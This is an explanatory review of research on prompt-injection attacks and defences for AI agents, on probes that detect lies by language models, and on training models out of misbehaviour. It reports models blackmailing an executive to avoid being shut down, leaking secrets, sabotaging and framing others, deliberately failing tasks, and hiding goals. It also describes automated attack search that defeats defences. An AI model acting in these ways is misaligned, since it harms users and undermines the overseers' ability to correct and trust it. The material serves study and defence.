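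Meta SecAlign's utility fell from about 80% to 53.4%, but most of the stronger undefended models completed between 50% and 71% of AgentDyn's tasks under attack. The drop therefore doesn't show that Meta SecAlign rejected too many harmless instructions either. This comparison supports Li and colleagues' view that it is the most practical of the ten defences.

A defence can also get a low attack success rate by stopping the agent from doing anything. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, ProtectAI's detector and DRIFT had almost the same attack success rate, 0.9% and 0.8%, but under attack the agent completed 0.6% of its tasks with ProtectAI's detector and 27.1% with DRIFT. A reader comparing only attack success rates would rate the two defences as equally good, and CaMeL as better than both.

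### Objections to AgentDyn

Li and colleagues designed AgentDyn around known weaknesses of existing defences. Every task requires replanning and contains a helpful instruction, which surely isn't true of all the tasks people give agents. A defence's score on AgentDyn therefore reflects how it handles one kind of work and is little evidence of its average performance in use.

How much Tool Filter reduces task completion depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If half of a user's tasks are like AgentDojo's and half are like AgentDyn's, with no attacks, GPT-4o would complete about 61% of them undefended and 41% with Tool Filter. If only one task in ten is like AgentDyn's, it would complete about 67% with or without Tool Filter.

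Li et al. reply that agents constantly receive legitimate instructions from websites, banks and colleagues, and that existing benchmarks leave these instructions out. They support the claim with realistic examples but don't measure how common such tasks are. They also concede that AgentDyn is small and can't capture the full complexity of real use.

Two facts make the design look less unfair. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned in 2024 that Tool Filter would fail when an agent can't choose its tools in advance, and had asked for tasks to test this. Li and several of his co-authors also developed PIGuard and DRIFT, so the test included two of their own defences, and PIGuard was among the worst performers. DRIFT did better than the other system-level defences on utility, perhaps because the same researchers were thinking about replanning when they built it.

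Another objection is that AgentDyn's default attack uses the same fixed message as AgentDojo, which Li and colleagues say newer models have probably trained on. The attack succeeded in fewer than 1% of cases against undefended GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 5.0% against undefended GPT-5.1. With these models, a defence has almost no successful attacks to prevent, so the test mostly measures how much the defence reduces utility.

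For this reason, Li and colleagues based their main results on somewhat older models, because they thought these would expose the defences' structural flaws more clearly. They also tried other attacks on the three newer models, including one adapted to AgentDyn's scenarios, but success rates stayed below 6%. They conclude that research on attacks lags behind research on defences, and they present AgentDyn as mainly a test of utility. Their argument works for the utility results, which also hold for newer models. With no attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of tasks without a defence, but none with ProtectAI's detector, Tool Filter or CaMeL.

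The newer models may still be unsafe. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents. They found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 leading models in the contest.

The researchers also changed the system prompt, telling agents to complete tasks without asking the user for confirmation. Agents often stopped to ask when something unexpected happened, and because AgentDyn has no simulated user to answer, each question would have counted as a failure.

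In real use, asking the user might be the right thing to do, because they could refuse an unexpected payment request and stop an attack, or approve it and let a legitimate task continue. The added instruction removes this safeguard, so it may raise both utility and attack success compared with a more cautious agent. It also makes comparisons with AgentDojo less exact, since differences in the results could partly come from the prompt.

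### Checking actions instead of text

A guard that examines what the agent is about to do can ignore a strange instruction unless the instruction leads to a dangerous action. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check each tool call before the agent carries it out. Their training data included sets of agent runs that started identically, after which the agent did something unsafe in one run and either refused or continued safely in the others. They added harmless runs with the same tools so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat a particular tool as a warning sign.

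With a Qwen model as the agent, the guard reduced average attack success across AgentDojo and AgentDyn by 77.3% compared with no guard, while utility fell by only 2.8 points on average. This is a much better trade-off than most of the earlier defences achieved on AgentDyn. The result is somewhat weaker evidence of generalisation, however, because AgentDyn was already public and its lessons about helpful instructions could have influenced the guard's design.

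### New attacks on the same tasks

New tasks mainly reduced utility, but new attacks can reduce security just as much, even when the user tasks stay the same. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published an extension of AgentDojo that fixed bugs and added injection tasks for running malicious software, stealing large amounts of data and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent it tested used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the agent frequently carried out the new malicious tasks.

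The institute also worked with its British counterpart to develop new attacks on the same agent. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace suite's user tasks and held out the rest for testing. On the held-out tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The attacks developed on workspace tasks also worked in the other three suites.

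Attacks also succeeded more often when they were repeated. On five injection tasks chosen by CAISI, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. AgentDojo normally gives each attack one attempt, so its scores can understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

AgentDojo has since adopted the extension's new data-theft tasks, according to *agentdojo inspect*, the official description of the extended version. This probably explains why Bhagwatkar and colleagues count 949 attack cases, 320 more than in the original version. Pairing eight new injection tasks with each of the 40 workspace user tasks would add exactly 320. Two AgentDojo scores may therefore come from different sets of cases.

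In October 2025, Bhagwatkar and colleagues criticised AgentDojo and similar benchmarks more generally. They placed a language model between the tools and a GPT-4o agent, and instructed this model to delete anything suspicious from each tool reply. This simple filter reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero, with a utility under attack of 69%. They concluded that the benchmark had become too easy, and reported flawed success measures, programming errors and, above all, weak attacks. They released a corrected version and proposed a procedure that moves on to stronger attacks when simple ones fail.

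Their filter wasn't among the ten defences in the AgentDyn test. It takes the user's request as input, so it might classify a bank's demand for a password as relevant to a payment. It might instead delete the demand as an instruction the user never gave.

The effect of stronger attacks is especially clear for the training method behind Meta SecAlign. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, trained a newer Qwen model with each method and attacked the results on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts per case. Attacks that adapted to the model succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the untrained model, 78.8% after Meta SecAlign's training and 8.8% after SecPO's. Meta SecAlign's training did raise the median cost of a successful attack from $0.43 to $2.56. The comparison comes from the paper proposing the rival method, but it suggests that the 1.9% on AgentDojo depended heavily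 on the use of a fixed attack.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new attacks. It keeps the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but generates new attack text for each agent and defence. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, suggests why some worked better than others and writes a new attack. AutoDojo tries the attack on several user tasks, adds the result to the list and repeats the process a few times. The attacker sees only whether an attempt succeeded, not how the agent or its defence works.

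Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models and found that fixed attacks often greatly overstate how well a defence works. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero. AutoDojo produced successful attacks against four of them, raising the attack success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28.0%. Progent was the exception, but a GPT-4o-mini agent using Progent completed only 3.8% of AgentDyn tasks under attack.

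Three researchers worked on both AutoDojo and AgentDyn, so AutoDojo isn't an entirely independent check on AgentDyn. But it helps explain why security and utility are so hard to combine. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much the user leaves open. In some, the user specifies the action and all its details. In others, the user specifies the action but the agent has to find details such as an amount or an address. In the most open tasks, the user asks the agent to do whatever a message or document says.

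Attacks succeeded far more often on the most open-ended tasks. AgentDyn includes tasks of this kind, for example following a colleague's emailed instructions for updating a project. A defence that blocked all outside instructions would also block the user's task, and the user's request isn't detailed enough for the agent to check the instructions against it.

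## Lie detectors tested on new kinds of lie

Whether a model has lied depends on what it believes, so code can't check for a lie the way it can check whether an agent has sent money to an attacker. A model that names the wrong capital of Australia is lying if it knows the right one, and is otherwise mistaken. Researchers try to tell the difference with probes that read the model's activations. These probes usually do very well on the kind of lie they were trained on and much worse on others.

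### How a probe learns to detect lies

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training method, which doesn't need any real lies. Each training example has two versions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same text as the model's reply in both versions, for example "The blue whale is the", and record the activations. The text stops before the sentence becomes true or false, so the probe can only separate the two versions by how the instructions changed the model's internal state.

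The probe works like Fomin's detectors of malicious prompts, except that it averages its score over the reply instead of reading a single point.

Testing the probe requires real lies, so it also requires a definition of lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from the benchmark Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025). Under that definition, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie.

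### Liars' Bench

The seven datasets in Liars' Bench contain 72,863 lies and honest replies generated by four open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families.

| Dataset | The lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model says something false because its instructions tell it to |
| Convincing game | It tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
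| Insider trading | It conceals that it traded on inside information |
| Harm-pressure choice | It picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it can answer correctly |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | It denies knowing the answer to such a question |
| Gender secret | After special training, it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it |
| Soft trigger | After special training, it answers falsely when a trigger appears |

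The benchmark sets each detector's threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, probes trained on paired instructions perform close to chance on most of the datasets.

Al Zami and colleagues measured how much worse lie-detection probes on Llama-3.3-70B perform on datasets they weren't trained on. They trained each probe on one of six datasets, five from Liars' Bench plus the paired instructions. The average AUROC was 0.983 on the dataset a probe was trained on and 0.732 on the other five. In 6 of the 30 pairings of different training and test datasets, the probe did worse than guessing.

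The knowledge reports were the hardest to detect. The benchmark's own probe has an AUROC of 0.12 on them for Llama-3.3-70B. A language-model judge that reads the conversation does best on the benchmark overall, but it can't detect these lies either, because nothing in the text shows whether the model knows the answer.

### How a score can fall below chance

With an AUROC of 0.12, the probe gives the honest reply a higher deception score than the lie in 88 of 100 random pairs. It must be responding to something that correlates with deception in its training data but with honesty in the knowledge reports.

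The wording of the replies is the most obvious explanation for the probe's low score. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 deny knowing the answer, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. A detector that flagged every denial and nothing else would catch 89.9% of the lies and correctly pass 93.3% of the honest replies. Its AUROC would be the average of the two, 0.916. A detector that treated every denial as a sign of honesty would score 0.084. The benchmark's probe scores close to that, although its score alone doesn't prove that it responds to denials.

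Reversing the probe's output would raise its score of 0.12 to 0.88, but would ruin its results on the datasets where it works. Someone monitoring a deployed model couldn't tell when to reverse it, because they wouldn't know which kind of lie was coming.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same failure on a Mistral model. A standard probe scored 0.14 on the knowledge reports when reading an early layer and 0.13 when reading a later one. A probe trained on half of the dataset and tested on the other half scored about 0.95. However, that probe could have done well by learning to recognise denials, so its score does not prove that the model's activations reveal its lies.

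### Good ranking with no lies caught

On Llama, reading a different layer greatly improved the ranking. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes with the benchmark's method and found an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40, the middle of the model. But at the benchmark's threshold, the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies.

A probe can rank nearly every pair of lie and honest reply correctly but flag nothing if all the scores in a dataset are below the threshold. This would happen, for example, if the threshold were 4 and lies scored around 2 and honest replies around 1.

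Setting a new threshold for each dataset doesn't fully solve the problem. When Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest replies, the same probe caught 32% of the lies on average, and their best detector caught 47%. AUROC gives equal weight to every pairing of an honest reply with a lie, while a 1% threshold depends only on the few honest replies with the highest scores. If those few score higher than most of the lies, a detector can rank most pairs correctly and still miss most lies.

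Small errors in setting a lie detector's threshold can change a headline result. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated an influential 2025 experiment that had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. After they corrected the published code that set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

### Lies and honest denials in the same words

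Al Zami and colleagues showed that a detector can also succeed on the knowledge reports for the wrong reason. They built detectors from role-play, without using any replies from the benchmark. They had the model play honest and deceptive characters, averaged its activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. A reply's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

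Existing role-play detectors had no characters who pretend not to know things, so the team added four, along with six honest counterparts. A detector made only from these new characters reached 91% balanced accuracy on the knowledge reports. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing gives 50%.

The detector flagged 88% of the lies and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials, but these false alarms hardly affected the overall result because honest denials are rare in the dataset.

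Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were true. A detector that reads only the text can't do better than guessing, because every reply is identical.

The lies and honest denials still answer different questions, so a detector might partly separate them by topic. To see how well a detector could do this by luck, the team also scored 1,000 random directions. The table gives AUROCs on Llama. The second row is the layer-40 probe that flagged no lies at the benchmark's threshold, and the last row is the AUROC that only the best 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

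| Detector | All knowledge reports | Identical replies only |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every denial | 0.916 | 0.500 |
| Probe trained on paired instructions | 0.936 | 0.779 |
| Earlier role-play detector | 0.593 | 0.715 |
| Role-play detector with the new characters added | 0.912 | 0.721 |
| Knowledge detector | 0.865 | 0.793 |
| Upper limit for random directions | 0.926 | 0.733 |

Adding the new characters raised the role-play detector's score on the full dataset from 0.593 to 0.912. The gain almost disappeared on identical replies, where both versions scored within the range of random directions, although 0.721 would have looked like a modest success compared with guessing.

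To build the knowledge detector, the team used a different comparison. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about private details of real places, and inserted the same denial as the reply to each. They then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. Because the replies were identical, their wording can't have produced the resulting direction. On identical replies, the detector did better than the random directions for Llama and Mistral, and narrowly for Qwen, but not for Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies.

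Wording affects even this detector outside the controlled test. Removing the part of it that responds to denials lowered its AUROC on all the knowledge reports from 0.865 to 0.349 but hardly changed its score on identical replies.

The ordinary probe also beat the random directions on identical replies, and its score was not statistically different from the knowledge detector's. On Llama, it evidently detects something besides wording, even though it is useless at the benchmark's threshold.

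### Whether the model believes the opposite

All these results assume that the statements labelled as lies in the benchmark are actually lies, which Cooney and colleagues doubt for many test sets. A model playing a character may temporarily adopt the character's beliefs, in which case its false statements are sincere. A model trained to give a false answer may do so automatically, without internally representing the answer as false. Cooney and colleagues also report mislabelled cases in the harm-pressure part of Liars' Bench.

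The disagreement is partly about the definition of a lie. Liars' Bench counts a false statement as a lie if the model shows in another context that it believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues count it only if the model knows at the time that it is lying, because a detector is unlikely to find a belief that isn't active.

The researchers examined seven existing families of "model organisms", models trained to misbehave in a known way, and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly hide. They then trained 13 of their own, whose written reasoning states the hidden belief while the final answer denies it. One believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine word forms when the user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but claims not to know the user's gender when asked directly.

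The researchers removed every test reply whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. They also checked that the beliefs affected tasks unlike those in training. The gender models built on the newer of two base models acted on their belief in 78% of such tasks. The models trained to fail maths questions in English on purpose reasoned about doing so in 94%.

The table compares three detectors on these models and on ordinary models instructed or pressured through prompts to lie. The figures are medians, and each detector's threshold is again set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

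| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on paired instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe, introduced in the study, reads the model's activations as it answers whether it has just lied. It ranks trained lies no better than the older probe does, but its threshold transfers better. The third detector looks for a pattern in how strongly the model prefers "yes" or "no" on each of 50 unrelated questions.

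A fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison with the other detectors favours it, because the test includes only lies that the reasoning reveals.

To find the cause of the drop, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make models keep the gender secret without special training. The older probe and the unrelated questions still did about as well as guessing on this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its later drop.

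### Aletheia's Quest

Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 competition organised by Cadenza Labs, tested lie detectors on ten held-out datasets and ranked them by average AUROC. The lies came from specially trained models and from models prompted to lie. Al Zami and colleagues compared their detectors with the 30 published entries on the eight datasets they could run. They fixed their procedure before looking at any test data but report two later departures from it.

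On Liars' Bench, a combination of their extended role-play detector and their knowledge detector did better than the ordinary probe at the same layer, averaging 0.906 on Llama's datasets compared with 0.778. The order reversed on the competition's datasets, where the combination averaged 0.657, which would have placed it 16th, and the ordinary probe averaged 0.784, which would have placed it 5th. The combination scored only 0.189 on one dataset.

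Al Zami and colleagues had added characters to their detector because earlier detectors failed on the knowledge reports. They used the benchmark's results to guide their design, which is a mild form of tuning by selection, though they didn't train on its replies. The competition also used different models, so the reversal can't be attributed to the new kinds of lie alone.

Including the models' written reasoning mattered almost as much as the choice of detector. The main test left it out, as the competition's starter code did. Keeping it raised the combination's average to 0.758, enough for 7th place.

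Among entries with access to the models' internals, the winner asked each suspect model to judge its own transcript. The competition ranked entries by AUROC, so the ranking doesn't show whether any entry would work at a threshold fixed in advance.

### Training on 28 families

Most of these probes were trained on narrow data, such as simple facts under two sets of instructions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), of the research organisation FAR.AI, tried a much broader training set called FIBS, which contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood.

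A reader can identify nearly all the falsehoods from the conversation itself or from common knowledge, for example when the assistant misreports a tool's result. The labels therefore don't depend on a particular model's beliefs, so the same transcripts can train probes for any model. The researchers made about three quarters of the data by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to existing conversations.

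Researchers tested the probes on 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent works on a user's task while secretly pursuing a second one. After each step, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, inserted "Yes" and "No" as answers, and used the difference between the probe's scores for the two. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on the largest Qwen model.

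Increasing the training data from 39,000 transcripts to the full set of about 153,000 further raised the AUROC for all four types of probe on all three of the largest models. The gain was statistically clear in 9 of these 12 cases, but most gains were below 0.03.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the variety of the 28 families separately and found that it had little effect. They trained 640 probes on the largest Qwen model, keeping the number of transcripts fixed while varying how many families the transcripts came from. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a clear gain from more families and one showed a small loss. Nearly all the gains occurred with 6,000 transcripts, mostly when several families replaced a single one. With 39,000 transcripts, 14 families and 28 families gave results within 0.005 of each other.

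No family has more than 8,000 transcripts, so the researchers needed many families to reach 153,000 in total. They therefore couldn't test how well a probe would do after training on that many transcripts from only one or two families. Having 28 families also adds less variety than it might seem to, since 19 of them use the same format, a conversation followed by a question about it.

The test scenarios were new, but the probe still read a short answer to a question about the assistant's conduct, as it had during most of its training. This shared format may be an important reason the probe transferred well. The "Did you lie?" probe, whose threshold held up best on trained lies, relies on a similar question.

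Larger probes don't explain most of the gain either. On new transcripts from the FIBS families, the simplest type of probe had an AUROC of 0.925 and the most complex 0.998. In SHADE-Arena, the four probe types scored within 0.05 of each other on every larger model except Kimi K3, where the two best scored 0.98 and the simplest 0.89.

Even on Kimi K3, a probe's size mattered less than how much of the conversation it read. A probe with 5.5 million parameters that read the whole final exchange scored 0.98, while one with 11 million that read a single position scored 0.94. Part of the gap may come from training settings that were poorly suited to the larger probe. Moustafa and colleagues also found that more complex probes helped only in some cases.

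The size of the tested model made a more consistent difference. Every probe did far worse on the smallest Qwen and Nemotron models than on the larger ones. Cooney and colleagues saw the same tendency in prompted lies from 31 models.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probe on lies that can't be identified from the conversation alone, using seven of the UK institute's model organisms and one of their own. The median AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.75 for the best probes in the earlier study, although the two test sets aren't identical. Scores ranged from 0.63, for the model that fails maths questions on purpose, to almost 1. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies.

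The extra training data may not explain this result. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, without using a probe. This method also had a median AUROC of 0.91.

The researchers' own model organism provides another control for wording. It secretly promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers but not to users of the free version, and it tells both groups that it has no such goal. This denial is a lie only when made to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. It also flagged almost none of the model's honest denials of other goals to business customers, so it wasn't just detecting the type of customer.

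### One general detector or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue for using several detectors, each matched to a kind of deception. They wrote pairs of honest and deceptive instructions for concealment, bluffing, lying under pressure and other types, trained a probe on each pair, and tested the probes on ten datasets with a small Gemma model. The probe trained on the standard pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative averaged 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

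The largest gain was on a set of questions where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. The standard probe scored 0.374, and the probe trained on lying under pressure scored 0.697.

The 0.797 figure is too optimistic as a forecast because the researchers picked each probe after seeing its test score. In their experiments on artificial data, where they knew the type of deception in advance, the matched probes often beat the standard one.

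Some evidence suggests that variety alone doesn't produce a good general detector. Cooney and colleagues trained the older type of probe on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. When Al Zami and colleagues extended their role-play from 30 questions to 150, the more diverse questions did no better than extra questions of the original kind.

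Training a probe on several kinds of real lie looks more useful. In Al Zami and colleagues' tests on Llama, a probe trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the dataset left out, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Some of that gain may come from having more data, as it did in FIBS.

FIBS is the strongest case for one general detector, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Hollinsworth and colleagues never compared their probes with probes matched to each test, and they partly matched the detector to the threat by changing the question they asked. On BashArena, a set of system-administration tasks with secret goals such as disabling a firewall, asking about "a hidden side task" raised the AUROC by up to 0.12 over a more general question. They preferred the specific question there because the general one caused false alarms in long tasks.

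Changing one probe's question to match the threat keeps false alarms from adding up, as they can across several probes. Five probes that each flag 1% of honest replies could together flag up to 5%, so each would need a stricter threshold to keep the total at 1%, and would then miss more lies. But an operator using a single probe still has to know which kind of deception to ask about.

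## Training against blackmail scenarios and testing on other misbehaviour

A lie detector can at best report that a model has misbehaved, so developers also try to train misbehaviour out of the model. They then need to know whether the model behaves better in general or only in situations that resemble its training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an unusually detailed account of one such attempt. The attempt began with staged scenarios in which Claude and many other models resorted to blackmail.

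### The 2025 scenarios

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) put 16 models from several developers in the role of Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional company. In the main scenario, Alex has instructions to serve American interests. It learns from the company's emails that Kyle Johnson, an executive who is having an affair, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and install a replacement with different goals. The emails also rule out gentler ways than blackmail to stop him, since his colleagues have already failed to change his mind and the chief executive is out of reach.

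Anthropic ran this scenario 100 times with each model. It also ran two variants. In one, the replacement has the same goals as Alex. In the other, Alex is safe from replacement but disagrees with the company's new direction, and a rival company asks Alex for secret defence blueprints. The table gives the share of runs in which each of a selection of models misbehaved.

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and conflicting goals | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking blueprints, with conflicting goals only |
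|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Testing only for blackmail would have made Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick look fairly safe, although both often leaked the blueprints. When the models faced neither a threat nor conflicting goals, none blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked anything, in one of 100 runs.

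Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when the system prompt prohibited using personal affairs as leverage.

These rates are weak evidence of how often models would do such things in ordinary use. Anthropic repeatedly adjusted the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave, and it knew of no similar case in a real deployment. The prompts also place the affair and the shutdown close together, which may suggest to a model that it is supposed to connect them.

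### Training on near copies of the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix the problem. Its main measure is the average misbehaviour rate across three groups of honeypot scenarios: chances to commit blackmail, to sabotage a competing AI's research, and to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, the model used in most of the experiments, misbehaved in 22% of cases. Its pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it couldn't have read about the test.

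Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats without tool use, which had worked for chatbots but didn't transfer well to agents. They suggest that in an unfamiliar agent scenario, the model reverts to what it learned from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

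The team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then collected the model's answers, kept about 10,000 in which it behaved properly, and trained it on those. Despite this similarity to the test, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

The answers were correct but often poorly reasoned. In one answer, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats declines to sabotage a rival system, but only after a long analysis of how the rival threatens its goals. To get better answers, the researchers added a passage to the system prompt. In the most effective version, they told the model to respect rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed this passage before training, so the model learned to give such answers without being told to.

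Training on these answers cut misbehaviour to about 3%. In both sets of answers, the model left the honeypot alone, but in the second set it more often explained why. Increasing the training data from about 30 million tokens (word fragments) to 85 million cut the rate further, to about 1%.

### Advice to people with ethical dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues then tried training data that looked much less like the test. In the "difficult advice" dataset, a user describes a dilemma and Claude advises them. For example, someone in charge of security for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude doesn't use tools, and its own future isn't at stake.

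To make the dataset, the researchers had Claude write a scenario based on a section of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Claude then revised the user's question, drafted an answer with extra guidance in the system prompt, and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. The table shows the results of leaving out one of the revisions.

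| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Imitation honeypots, plain answers (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Imitation honeypots, answers that discuss values (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| The same method with more data (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice (3 million) | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, questions not revised | 2% |
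| Difficult advice, answers not rewritten | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice achieved the same result as training on 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots. Revising the questions may not have mattered, since the difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error. But the advice had almost no effect without the rewritten answers.

Being different from the test therefore isn't enough to make training data effective. The advice and honeypot data also differ in both their scenarios and how their answers were produced. According to the full study, the honeypot answers were generated with a modified system prompt and didn't go through the final rewriting step. Rewriting them in the same way might have made the honeypot training more efficient too, but the study didn't test this.

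The advice also resembles the test in subject matter. The process that produced it began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers: a willingness to take extreme action in pursuit of the model's own interests. Many of the dilemmas involve breaking rules or avoiding oversight. The model had therefore seen many discussions of the same ethical problem, though none in anything like the test's format.

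### The held-out assessment

Anthropic also has a broader test, its automated alignment assessment. In audits of this kind, a language model simulates users and situations, and the developer scores the tested model for many kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user, helping with misuse and trying to disable safety monitoring.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, training on prompts very similar to the honeypot test did not improve performance on this assessment. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 and the models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot sets.

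This is the study's most important evidence that the advice taught something general. The assessment tests generalisation better than the honeypots do, although Kutasov and colleagues call both held out. The honeypots were kept out of the advice training, but the researchers compared many training sets by their honeypot scores, and they describe trying out variants as one of the most important parts of the work. Selecting training sets this way tunes them to the honeypots, though that can't plausibly explain a fall from 22% to 1%.

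Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of the assessment, so their results may not match those from the version Anthropic uses now. Anthropic also trained the models, designed both tests and ran them. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 because its weights aren't public. Selective reporting is somewhat less of a worry because the study includes several results unflattering to Anthropic, including the failure of its first method.

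### Documents and stories about well-behaved AI

In another set of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues changed the model's general picture of AI before teaching it to chat. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They then trained it on a small, general set of chats.

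Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures cover only blackmail and come from models at an earlier stage of training, so they can't be compared with the 22% and 1% in the other experiments. A rate of 19% is still high, but the documents and stories hadn't shown the model how to handle a situation like the test. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, with narration describing the character's reasoning and feelings. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the documents alone.

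The researchers checked whether models had only memorised the constitution. Models that recalled more of it tended to answer open questions in line with it and to blackmail less. But the answers changed depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the model doesn't fully apply the description of Claude to itself.

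The improvements also lasted through a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Versions of a smaller model that behaved better before this stage still behaved better after it. But Kutasov and colleagues chose tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so this doesn't show that the improvements would survive training on tasks that reward something else. They say their methods may not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

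A separate experiment used chats in which users make harmful requests, with added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts. Although the tools were never useful for the request, the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots, which supports the view that the original safety training was too narrow.

### How tuning on a test can hide the problem

Kutasov and colleagues argue that training on near copies of a test is risky because it can remove a warning sign without fixing its cause. They regard blackmail as a symptom of a much broader fault in the model, which might remain even if training on blackmail scenarios stops the blackmail.

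Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of honeypots and in 5% of a wide range of situations that nobody tests. Its developer trains it on imitation honeypots, and the honeypot rate falls to 1% while the other rate stays at 5%, so users are no safer in the untested situations. The developer also has less reason to look for a deeper cause, because the model now rarely misbehaves in the test.

Training on imitations of the honeypots has also made the test less informative, because the developer would now expect a low rate whether or not the underlying fault was gone. A fall to 1% after a change unrelated to the honeypots would have suggested that the fault was gone.

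Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on a failure when the problem is narrow, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak. But it is hard to tell whether a problem is narrow, and to find out, a developer needs a second test that the training didn't imitate. Anthropic's second test showed that the honeypot training hadn't helped more broadly.

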